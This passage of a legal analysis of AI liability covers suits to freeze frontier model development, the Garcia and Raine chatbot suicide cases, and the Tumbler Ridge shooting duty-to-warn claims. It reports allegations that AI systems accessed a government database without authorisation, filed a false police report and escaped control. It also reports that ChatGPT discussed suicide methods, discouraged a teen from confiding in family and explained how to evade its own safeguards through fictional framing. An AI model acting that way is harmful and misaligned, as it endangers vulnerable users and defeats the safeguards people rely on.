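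Spending money on precautions does much less to establish standing when the danger is not imminent. In *Clapper*, lawyers and journalists had paid to travel abroad because they feared that the government was intercepting their calls. The Supreme Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to guard against a threat that is not certainly impending. If Hunt had bought a generator in case AI brought down the power grid, the purchase would not have helped him establish standing.

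State law can be more generous, and four nonprofits relied on that when they asked a California state court on 12 November 2026 to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm, which is close to the complaint about missing halt plans. The nonprofits are suing under a statute against unlawful and unfair business practices, not in negligence. Under that statute, a court can grant an injunction without awarding damages.

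A private claimant under that statute must have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in a case brought by a doctors' association that had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy. The spending must respond to the challenged practice itself, so the cost of preparing the lawsuit does not count. Federal courts are less receptive, and the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that a group cannot gain standing simply by spending money to campaign against a defendant's conduct.

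The nonprofits have also addressed two weaknesses in Hunt's case. They sued several leading developers at once, so the companies cannot as easily argue that customers would switch to a competitor, although developers abroad would be unaffected. Hunt wrote about what AI might do, but the nonprofits list things they say it has done, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

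### Injunctions against threatened harm

Courts can forbid a wrong before it happens, and have done so most readily in nuisance cases. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company was burying hazardous chemicals above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois, with a permit from the state's environmental agency. Experts testified that the ground would subside and the chemicals could then leak into the water or explode. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste before any disaster happened, because substantial injury was highly probable.

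Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought the test was too strict. He wrote that if the possible harm is severe enough, a court should require a lower probability before it steps in. His reasoning is similar to Hand's formula, and his opinion is probably the most useful precedent for someone who wants to stop a dangerous training run, although it is only a concurrence. In federal court, the Supreme Court held in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a claimant who wants an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible.

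AI risk resembles the Wilsonville site in that the defendant's own activity creates the danger and money could not repair the worst outcome, but the danger from AI is harder to prove. The villagers' experts could explain how a landfill above a particular mine would fail, while experts on AI disagree about how a catastrophe would come about and how likely it is. The Wilsonville trial also took 104 days, and a developer might replace the disputed model before a trial that long ended.

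State governments are better placed than private claimants because attorneys general can usually sue under consumer protection statutes without proving an injury of their own. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 and on 28 September asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, according to the News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the order would bar OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails.

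Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly over children's safety and misleading claims about ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless the company can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, and no court had ruled on the nonprofits' suit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The site also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume without more safeguards. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI had already halted some training in August.

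### Should a judge stop a technology?

Lawyers seem doubtful, judging by a 2026 Law360 headline, "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say". Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who represents the nonprofits, evidently disagrees. In a commentary on the case, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of control problems substantial but the requested order much harder to justify. The order would ban any system more capable than the companies' best on the day of filing, and would stop AI from independently conducting research to build more capable AI. Hetzscholdt argues that proving a technology is risky does not prove that the law lets a court suspend it.

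The case for restraint rests partly on the limits of a court's competence. A judge hears from two sides, but a freeze would also affect patients waiting for a drug and businesses that depend on the models. OpenAI made a similar argument against Hunt, saying the court would have to balance competing interests across society. Different courts could also place conflicting demands on developers. Bot Mutiny notes a separate suit accusing several developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

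In 2008 two men asked the same federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The court dismissed the case. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2010, when the collider had already been running for months. It held that a speculative fear of future harm does not give standing and that the US government did not control the collider.

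The reply is that waiting for damage makes no sense when the damage could be extreme. Negligence law deters carelessness by making careless parties pay for harm afterwards, but after a large enough catastrophe there may be no company able to pay, and in the worst case no claimants or courts left. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's filing for investors, in which the company warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

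The imminence test also works badly for rare disasters. A 90% chance of losing $10,000 is an expected loss of $9,000, and a court would probably call it imminent. The court would probably call the catastrophe in the earlier halt-plan example speculative, even though its expected loss is $50 million a year.

Justice Ryan's approach would correct this, but under it almost any probability is high enough when the predicted harm is the end of the world, so the collider's opponents would have had a good case. A court therefore needs some evidence that the danger is real before it considers the size of the harm. AI claimants have more of that evidence than the collider's opponents did. Physicists who worked on the collider said it was safe, whereas the heads of several AI companies say their own technology could be catastrophic, and some of their systems have already escaped control.

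That evidence supports a limited order better than a freeze. A judge could require a developer to state in writing when it will stop a training run and to let an outside expert check that it does. This would do far less harm than a freeze if the fears proved wrong, and courts are used to supervising that kind of commitment. It would also come close to imposing the halt plan that Kierans and colleagues say the law already requires, though a claimant would still need a legal basis for requesting the order.

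A legislature could create a right to sue before any harm has happened. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court relaxed the usual requirements that harm be imminent and that a court be able to remedy it, because Congress had created a right to bring the challenge. Congress cannot remove the requirement of a concrete injury in federal court, but a state could let residents sue in its own courts over a missing safety plan before anyone was hurt. New York and Illinois instead barred private suits under their AI safety laws.

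## Raine, Garcia and the claims by chatbot users' families

Hunt's suit failed because he had not yet been injured. Families who blame a chatbot for a relative's suicide can easily show an injury, so their cases raise questions that the Hawaii court never reached, starting with whether an AI developer owes its users a duty of care.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play real and fictional people. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took its account of his death from his mother's complaint, which the judge had to accept as true when ruling on a motion to dismiss.

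Sewell talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He became withdrawn, and his parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few last messages with a chatbot he believed he loved, and killed himself.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Part of the complaint is about safety planning. Shazeer and De Freitas had built a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, but Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They then left and launched Character.AI, partly, Garcia alleged, to get around Google's safety rules.

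In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. The defendants had argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and so no duty to prevent his suicide. Florida law imposes such a duty on someone who takes custody of a person, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that nobody had custody of Sewell. Conway instead based the duty on a Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" of harming others must take precautions if they can control that risk. According to the complaint, the defendants knew the dangers and released the app anyway.

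Conway therefore treated the chatbot's release as an act that created a risk, whereas the judge in the Lime scooter case saw only a failure to protect people from someone else. If other courts follow Conway, developers will find it hard to argue that they owe their users no duty of care.

Conway also held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks and its chatbots' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. This distinction is hard to apply when a chatbot does harm through what it writes. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

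The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive a chatbot's speech. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. She found that the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She left the question open for later in the case. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory.

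Under Florida law, a customer who never read a product's warning cannot claim that an inadequate warning caused the injury. In her claim about warnings, Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway held that she did not also have to show a history of heeding warnings. Complaints about undisclosed risks usually lack a person who would have acted on the information, and a parent can therefore be that person.

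Conway also kept Google in the case. She accepted that it might be liable as the maker of a component, because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology and computing power. She also allowed a claim for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge, partly because Google's own researchers had studied the dangers of its models. Ignorance is a poor defence in negligence, where it is enough that the company should have known of the risk, although some companies may conclude that it is safer not to study risks.

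Garcia's claims did not go to trial. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that she settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google in January 2026, and that they also settled four other cases. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit. The ruling on duty is a trial judge's reading of Florida law on unproven facts, and no appeal court will review it.

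### Raine and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a California high school student, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

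Seven more suits followed in November. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated 12 cases as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. One judge now manages them all before trial. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it.

The original request covered eight cases. Five concerned deaths, including those of two minors. In the other three, the claimants alleged that ChatGPT had caused delusions or other psychological harm. All eight cases included claims of negligence, strict product liability and unfair business practices. Four also included a claim of negligence per se, based on California's criminal ban on assisting suicide.

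Murphy paused the cases until a permanent judge, Ethan Schulman, took over. In August 2026 Schulman approved the claimants' team of lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By then Microsoft was also a defendant. Lawyers filed four more suits on 14 October and expected them to be added to the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

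As of early December 2026, no trial date has been reported, nor any ruling on duty, breach or causation. A federal court may rule on these issues first. Judge Seeborg refused to pause a related suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

### The allegations about safety planning

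The coordinated cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the Raines allege that Altman brought the launch forward to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". Two later complaints, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), also allege that Altman overruled the safety team and that OpenAI squeezed months of testing into one week. They quote an employee who said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

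OpenAI's public statement on the Raine case, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), does not address the testing schedule. In July 2024, however, a spokesperson told The Washington Post that the company had not cut corners on safety, although the launch had been stressful for staff.

The employee's remark comes from the same newspaper report, which covered a new set of tests for catastrophic harm. Another month of testing whether GPT-4o could help build a biological weapon would probably have revealed nothing about how it responds to a depressed teenager. The Raines need evidence that a careful company would have tested long conversations about suicide, and that the results would have changed the product.

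The families also allege that OpenAI failed to warn users or parents about dangers it knew of, including emotional dependence on ChatGPT and the chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever a user believes. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) also criticises OpenAI's written instructions for its models. It alleges that older guidance instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced it with guidance to keep such conversations going without encouraging or enabling self-harm. The Raines call the newer guidance contradictory.

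On this account, OpenAI had a plan but it was a bad one. The Raines could quote the instructions because OpenAI had published them. When a company publishes its safety rules, claimants can attack them more easily.

In response, OpenAI says that the original complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively, and it has given the court the transcripts. It has not said publicly when it learned of particular risks. On the day the Raines sued, more than four months after Adam's death, it wrote in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Evidence that OpenAI knew this before he died would make the failure-to-warn claim much stronger.

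The third allegation, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, is that OpenAI guarded more strictly against copyright infringement than against self-harm. ChatGPT automatically refused some requests for copyrighted material, and OpenAI could shut down dangerous chats, but the Raines say that it never ended Adam's. In its statement, OpenAI does not address this point either, but says more generally that its safeguards guide distressed users towards help.

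The comparison shows that OpenAI could build an automatic refusal, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI should have used one here. Refusing to print song lyrics does the user very little harm, while cutting off a suicidal person might leave them more isolated. Alerting a parent or having an employee read the chat might be a better safeguard.

Those two precautions differ greatly in cost. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, OpenAI would need about 5,000 full-time reviewers, who might cost $500 million a year at $100,000 each. An automatic alert to the parents of teenage users would cost far less, so under Hand's formula leaving it out would be much harder to justify.

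OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and parents now receive safety notifications, according to *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026). The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule against using later improvements to prove negligence does not apply to strict product liability. A jury hearing both kinds of claim might therefore learn about the controls but be instructed to ignore them when deciding on negligence.

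### What internal documents could prove

The families' lawyers expect to question at least 20 company employees and collect terabytes of records, which could help either side. Jay Edelson, who represents the Raines, expects to show a jury that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release, Gizmodo reported.

| Allegation | What would help the families | What would help OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cut testing short | A planned test of long conversations that managers cancelled | Records showing that staff finished the relevant tests |
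| OpenAI hid known risks | A report from before April 2025 that safeguards weaken in long chats | Evidence that OpenAI discovered the weakness later |
| OpenAI protected copyright better than users | A proposal to interrupt dangerous chats that managers rejected because it would reduce use | Clinicians' advice that interrupting these chats could do harm |

A vague objection from the safety team would be less damaging than it sounds, because employees disagree about most launches and a manager who overrules one of them may have good reasons. It would be far worse for OpenAI if someone had predicted this particular failure and proposed an affordable remedy.

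Adam's own records also matter because, according to the Raines, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The families' lawyers will want to know what OpenAI had planned to do after a flag. If it had planned nothing, that would be close to the missing plan that Kierans and colleagues describe. If its rules required a person to review the chat and nobody did, the Raines would have the easier task of proving that OpenAI ignored its own plan.

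### Did the chatbot cause the death?

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, a deliberate act that broke the causal link between the death and anyone else's carelessness. On that view, a family could prove that a company had been reckless about safety and still lose the case.

The rule has two well-established exceptions. One covers jails, hospitals and others that have custody of a person they know to be at risk. The other covers a defendant whose carelessness causes a person to develop a mental condition in which they cannot resist a suicidal impulse. A California appeal court recognised the second exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), but said that suicide is a superseding cause if the person understood the act and could have refrained from it.

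Some of the coordinated cases fit the second exception fairly well, because the claimants say that ChatGPT gave a user delusions. Adam's case is harder to fit within it if he was already suicidal and understood what he was doing.

Many courts now ask whether suicide was one of the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless. If so, it makes little sense to say that the suicide breaks the causal link. This approach would help the Raines a great deal, because self-harm safeguards are meant to stop users from harming themselves. In *Garcia*, Conway considered suicide only when she discussed duty and did not rule on superseding cause.

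OpenAI's best precedent may be *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). A 24-year-old man killed himself after pastors had counselled him, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to do so. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot, like a pastor, is not a therapist. The Raines would reply that they accuse ChatGPT of much more than failing to refer Adam to a doctor, because they allege that it discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

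OpenAI also disputes causation on the facts. In its November 2025 answer, it said that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It adds that Adam described repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted, as MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports.

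Adam's earlier risk factors don't defeat the claim by themselves, because a company can generally be liable in negligence for making a vulnerable person's condition worse. But the Raines must still show that Adam would probably have lived if OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Even expert agreement that a better safeguard would have saved four in ten users in Adam's position might not be enough, because California courts have refused to compensate families for a lost chance of survival below 50%.

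A jury could treat the 100 directions to seek help as evidence that OpenAI took care, or as evidence that the system detected the danger 100 times and continued the conversation. According to the Raines' count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, or about 13 times for every direction to seek help. That ratio is crude, since one message can contain several mentions, and some of the mentions were presumably part of the advice to get help. A jury would learn more from reading the last few weeks of the transcript than from either number.

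### The other defences

Of the remaining defences, free speech is the only one a court has ruled on in these two sets of cases, and Conway's ruling was provisional. According to AEI, a think tank, Character.AI relied on many earlier decisions that dismissed claims that films, games or music had led a young person to suicide or murder. In one of them, *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne.

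The Raines can cite a California precedent in their favor. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station and said that the First Amendment did not protect the station. A chatbot responds to what one person has just written, which is closer to the disc jockey urging listeners on than to Osbourne's song, recorded years earlier for a general audience.

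A court may consider free speech when deciding whether there is a duty of care. Bambauer points out in *Negligent AI Speech* that duty rules already take free speech into account, but concludes that existing rules could be too broad or too narrow for AI, depending on which analogies judges choose.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from liability as the publisher of content that someone else provided. The law firm Houston Harbaugh asks whether it applies to machine-written text. It seems a poor fit for ChatGPT's replies to Adam, because no other person wrote them. OpenAI could argue that the replies drew on his prompts and on text by millions of other people, but a company loses the protection if it helped to create the content. Conway did not rule on Section 230, and there is no reported ruling on it in the California cases.

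OpenAI also blames Adam and the people around him. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes its claim that his "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care" contributed to the harm, as did other people's failure to respond to his distress. This defence, called comparative fault, normally reduces damages rather than ending the case. If a jury valued the family's loss at $10 million and assigned 30% of the fault to Adam, OpenAI would owe at most $7 million.

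A jury would have to judge Adam by the standard of a careful 16-year-old, not an adult. Some courts also refuse to reduce damages when the defendant's duty was to protect the person from self-harm. The New Jersey Supreme Court did so in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a case about a hospital patient. A California judge could extend this rule to chatbots, but OpenAI had much less control over Adam than a hospital has over a patient.

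The terms of use are probably OpenAI's weakest defence. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI cited unauthorised use and a limit on its liability. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and its policies prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. Gizmodo reported that Edelson told NBC News OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

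Minors in California can generally cancel their contracts, and courts are reluctant to enforce a waiver that excuses a company from liability for a death. A company's ban on a particular use also shows that it foresaw that use. OpenAI may have more success using its terms of use as evidence that it warned users, if it can show that Adam or his parents read them. No court has yet ruled on the comparative fault defence or the terms of use in these cases.

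### The social media verdicts

In March 2026, juries in two states found social media companies liable for harm to young people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Only the California verdict was for negligence. A Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their apps carelessly and failed to warn users. It awarded about $6 million, half of it punitive, to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. TikTok and Snap had already settled with her, according to Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026).

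New Mexico sued Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act, and the jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties. The state did not have to prove that Meta had breached a duty of care to a particular child or caused that child's injury. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October are taking a similar approach.

Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023) is the better guide to JCCP 5431. Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims because she did not think the law on defective goods suited social media platforms. She let the negligence claims go ahead despite the companies' free speech and Section 230 defences. If Schulman takes the same view of ChatGPT, the families could lose their strict liability claims and have to prove that OpenAI was negligent.

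The families have an easier case on Section 230 than the young woman in Los Angeles did, because other users made most of the content she saw. Causation is harder to prove for families whose relatives died. The young woman could testify about what the apps had done to her, and her jury did not have to decide whether a suicide had broken the causal link.

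## The Tumbler Ridge and Florida State shootings: a duty to warn

The people shot in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 are suing OpenAI over someone else's use of ChatGPT, whereas Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer themselves used the chatbots that their families blame. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI had learned that one of its users was dangerous and should have told the police.

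### What OpenAI knew

In June 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The claimants allege that OpenAI's investigators read the chats, decided that they "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people", and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

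On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

The two sides disagree about why OpenAI did not go to the police. The newer complaints allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect the company's image. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision, and denied that public relations played any role. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), OpenAI says its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for telling the police.

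If OpenAI applied that threshold in good faith, the claimants must show that the threshold was careless, perhaps because it required an attack to be imminent. If executives overrode it to protect the brand, OpenAI ignored its own plan, which is easier to challenge in court. Both accounts could be partly true, since the investigators allegedly found that the threat was credible, not that it was imminent.

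### The lawsuits so far

- **29 April 2026:** Seven victims or their families sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in San Francisco. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), lists claims that include negligence, wrongful death, product liability, and aiding and abetting.
- **2 September:** Thirty more people who were at the school sued, which brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.
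- **By 18 September:** OpenAI had filed dozens of motions arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.
- **21 September:** The province of British Columbia sued too. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* summarises its central allegation, that leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police.
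- **3 December:** Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).
- **7 December:** OpenAI asked for dismissal on the ground that it had no duty to alert the police, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

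As of early December, no ruling on duty has been reported.

OpenAI argues that the cases should be moved to British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health care and gun regulation. The move would also benefit OpenAI. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at somewhat under C$500,000, and British Columbia doesn't compensate families for grief. The province's Apology Act would also stop the claimants from using Altman's letter to the town, in which he said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police, as an admission of fault.

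In her sealing order, Corley found that OpenAI had given no specific, compelling reason for secrecy. She noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it, and she allowed only narrow redactions, including for chats about making weapons. The order does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. The filings, which became public on 8 December, show that the shooter moved from writing violent fantasies to discussing attacks on real places, according to McIntyre's *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT* (2026). In one of them, Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant, argues that the shooter showed alarming warning signs, according to Noovo Info's *Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

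The claimants' argument depends on the dates of those chats. If the shooter discussed real places before the June review, OpenAI's investigators could have read the messages. If she did so only on the second account, the claimants must argue that OpenAI should have recognised that a banned user had returned.

The province has a further problem because much of its loss is financial. It wants OpenAI to pay for a replacement school and mental health care, and it seeks an order changing how the company handles chats that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). In addition to applying the economic loss rule, US courts often refuse to make a negligent party reimburse a government for public services. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison* (1983), the Ninth Circuit held that a city could not recover the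 cost of an evacuation after a railway accident.

### The Florida State shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Bond reports that the accused man allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice and that Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has moved to dismiss, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

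OpenAI's argument that it did not know of the danger is stronger in the Florida case than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where it admits that it found the account alarming enough to ban. If no employee ever read the Florida chats, the claimant must show that OpenAI should have been looking for chats like these. She could also argue that the company knew whatever its software detected. Courts treat what employees learn at work as their employer's knowledge, but they have no settled rule about what a program detects.

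### The therapist's duty in *Tarasoff*

The leading case on warning others about a dangerous person is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers held him briefly, then let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior ordered staff to take no further steps to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. She was spending the summer in Brazil, and Poddar killed her after she returned.

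Tarasoff's parents sued, and the California Supreme Court let their claim against the therapists go ahead. It relied on the exception for special relationships, which can be with either the dangerous person or the potential victim. The therapists had no relationship with Tarasoff, but the court held that their relationship with Poddar was enough to create a duty of care.

The duty in *Tarasoff* arises when a therapist determines, or should have determined under the standards of the profession, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else. The therapist must then use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else, depending on the circumstances. The court held that the police officers owed Tarasoff no such duty, because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar.

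The therapists objected that they could not predict violence reliably and that patients would stop confiding in them. The court replied that they had only to exercise the ordinary skill of their profession, and that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

Later law narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. He killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because the offender had threatened no identifiable victim and a general warning would have done little good. A California statute now limits therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable victim or victims".

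In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeal court declined to follow *Tarasoff*, partly because psychiatrists have little control over patients who come voluntarily. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a danger to an identifiable group could justify breaking even a lawyer's confidentiality. That case concerned permission to disclose, not a duty, but its reasoning would fit the students of a named school better than *Thompson* would.

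### Therapist, platform or gun shop?

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI denies having the "special duty to warn" of a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. A therapist examines a limited number of patients and is trained to judge whether they are dangerous, whereas OpenAI sees typed text from an enormous number of strangers, many of whom are writing fiction or venting.

The claimants can answer that people confide in ChatGPT much as they would in a therapist, and that trained investigators had singled out this user. The objection about strangers is a good reason not to expect OpenAI to spot every threat, but it is weak once staff have read the chats and recommended calling the police. OpenAI could also stop serving the user, although in this case the user opened another account.

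OpenAI would probably prefer to be treated like an online platform. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died after buying contaminated heroin from someone he had met through a social networking site, and the Ninth Circuit held that the site owed him no duty of care. The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind Corley on federal law, and she would at least take *Dyroff* seriously on duty. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies did not aid and abet a terrorist attack just by failing to remove supporters of the group behind it, which makes the aiding-and-abetting claims in the Tumbler Ridge suits difficult.

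The comparison fails because ChatGPT wrote one side of each conversation. According to CP24, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made on a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT had explained how to get round its safeguards by presenting a shooting as fiction. If these reports are right, OpenAI did more than carry messages between users.

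The third comparison is with a supplier of dangerous instruments, such as a gun shop. A supplier's duty does not depend on a special relationship, because supplying the instrument is an act that creates a risk. This comparison best fits the chats in which ChatGPT gave practical help. It is weaker for the other chats, because most people use chatbots for harmless tasks such as homework and email, while guns have far fewer harmless uses.

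The claimants' best argument is probably that ChatGPT itself made the shooter more dangerous. OpenAI would then owe an ordinary duty of care under *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, and its failure to call the police would be one of several ways it breached that duty. *Garcia* offers the Florida claimant a similar argument. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT made the shooter more dangerous. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures suggest that ChatGPT's replies were careful, but so many refusals to one user are also a fairly clear sign that a person should review the account.

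### Privacy and false alarms

A duty to report users would have drawbacks for people who are not planning violence. Someone with violent thoughts may stop discussing them if doing so could lead to a police visit, and a visit from armed officers can itself be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis. A company that fears lawsuits may also report far too much, because nobody sues it for reports that turn out to be wrong.

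Suppose, for illustration, that 800 of a chatbot's 800 million users are planning an attack, and that its software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag 720 real planners and about 80,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the people flagged would be planning an attack.

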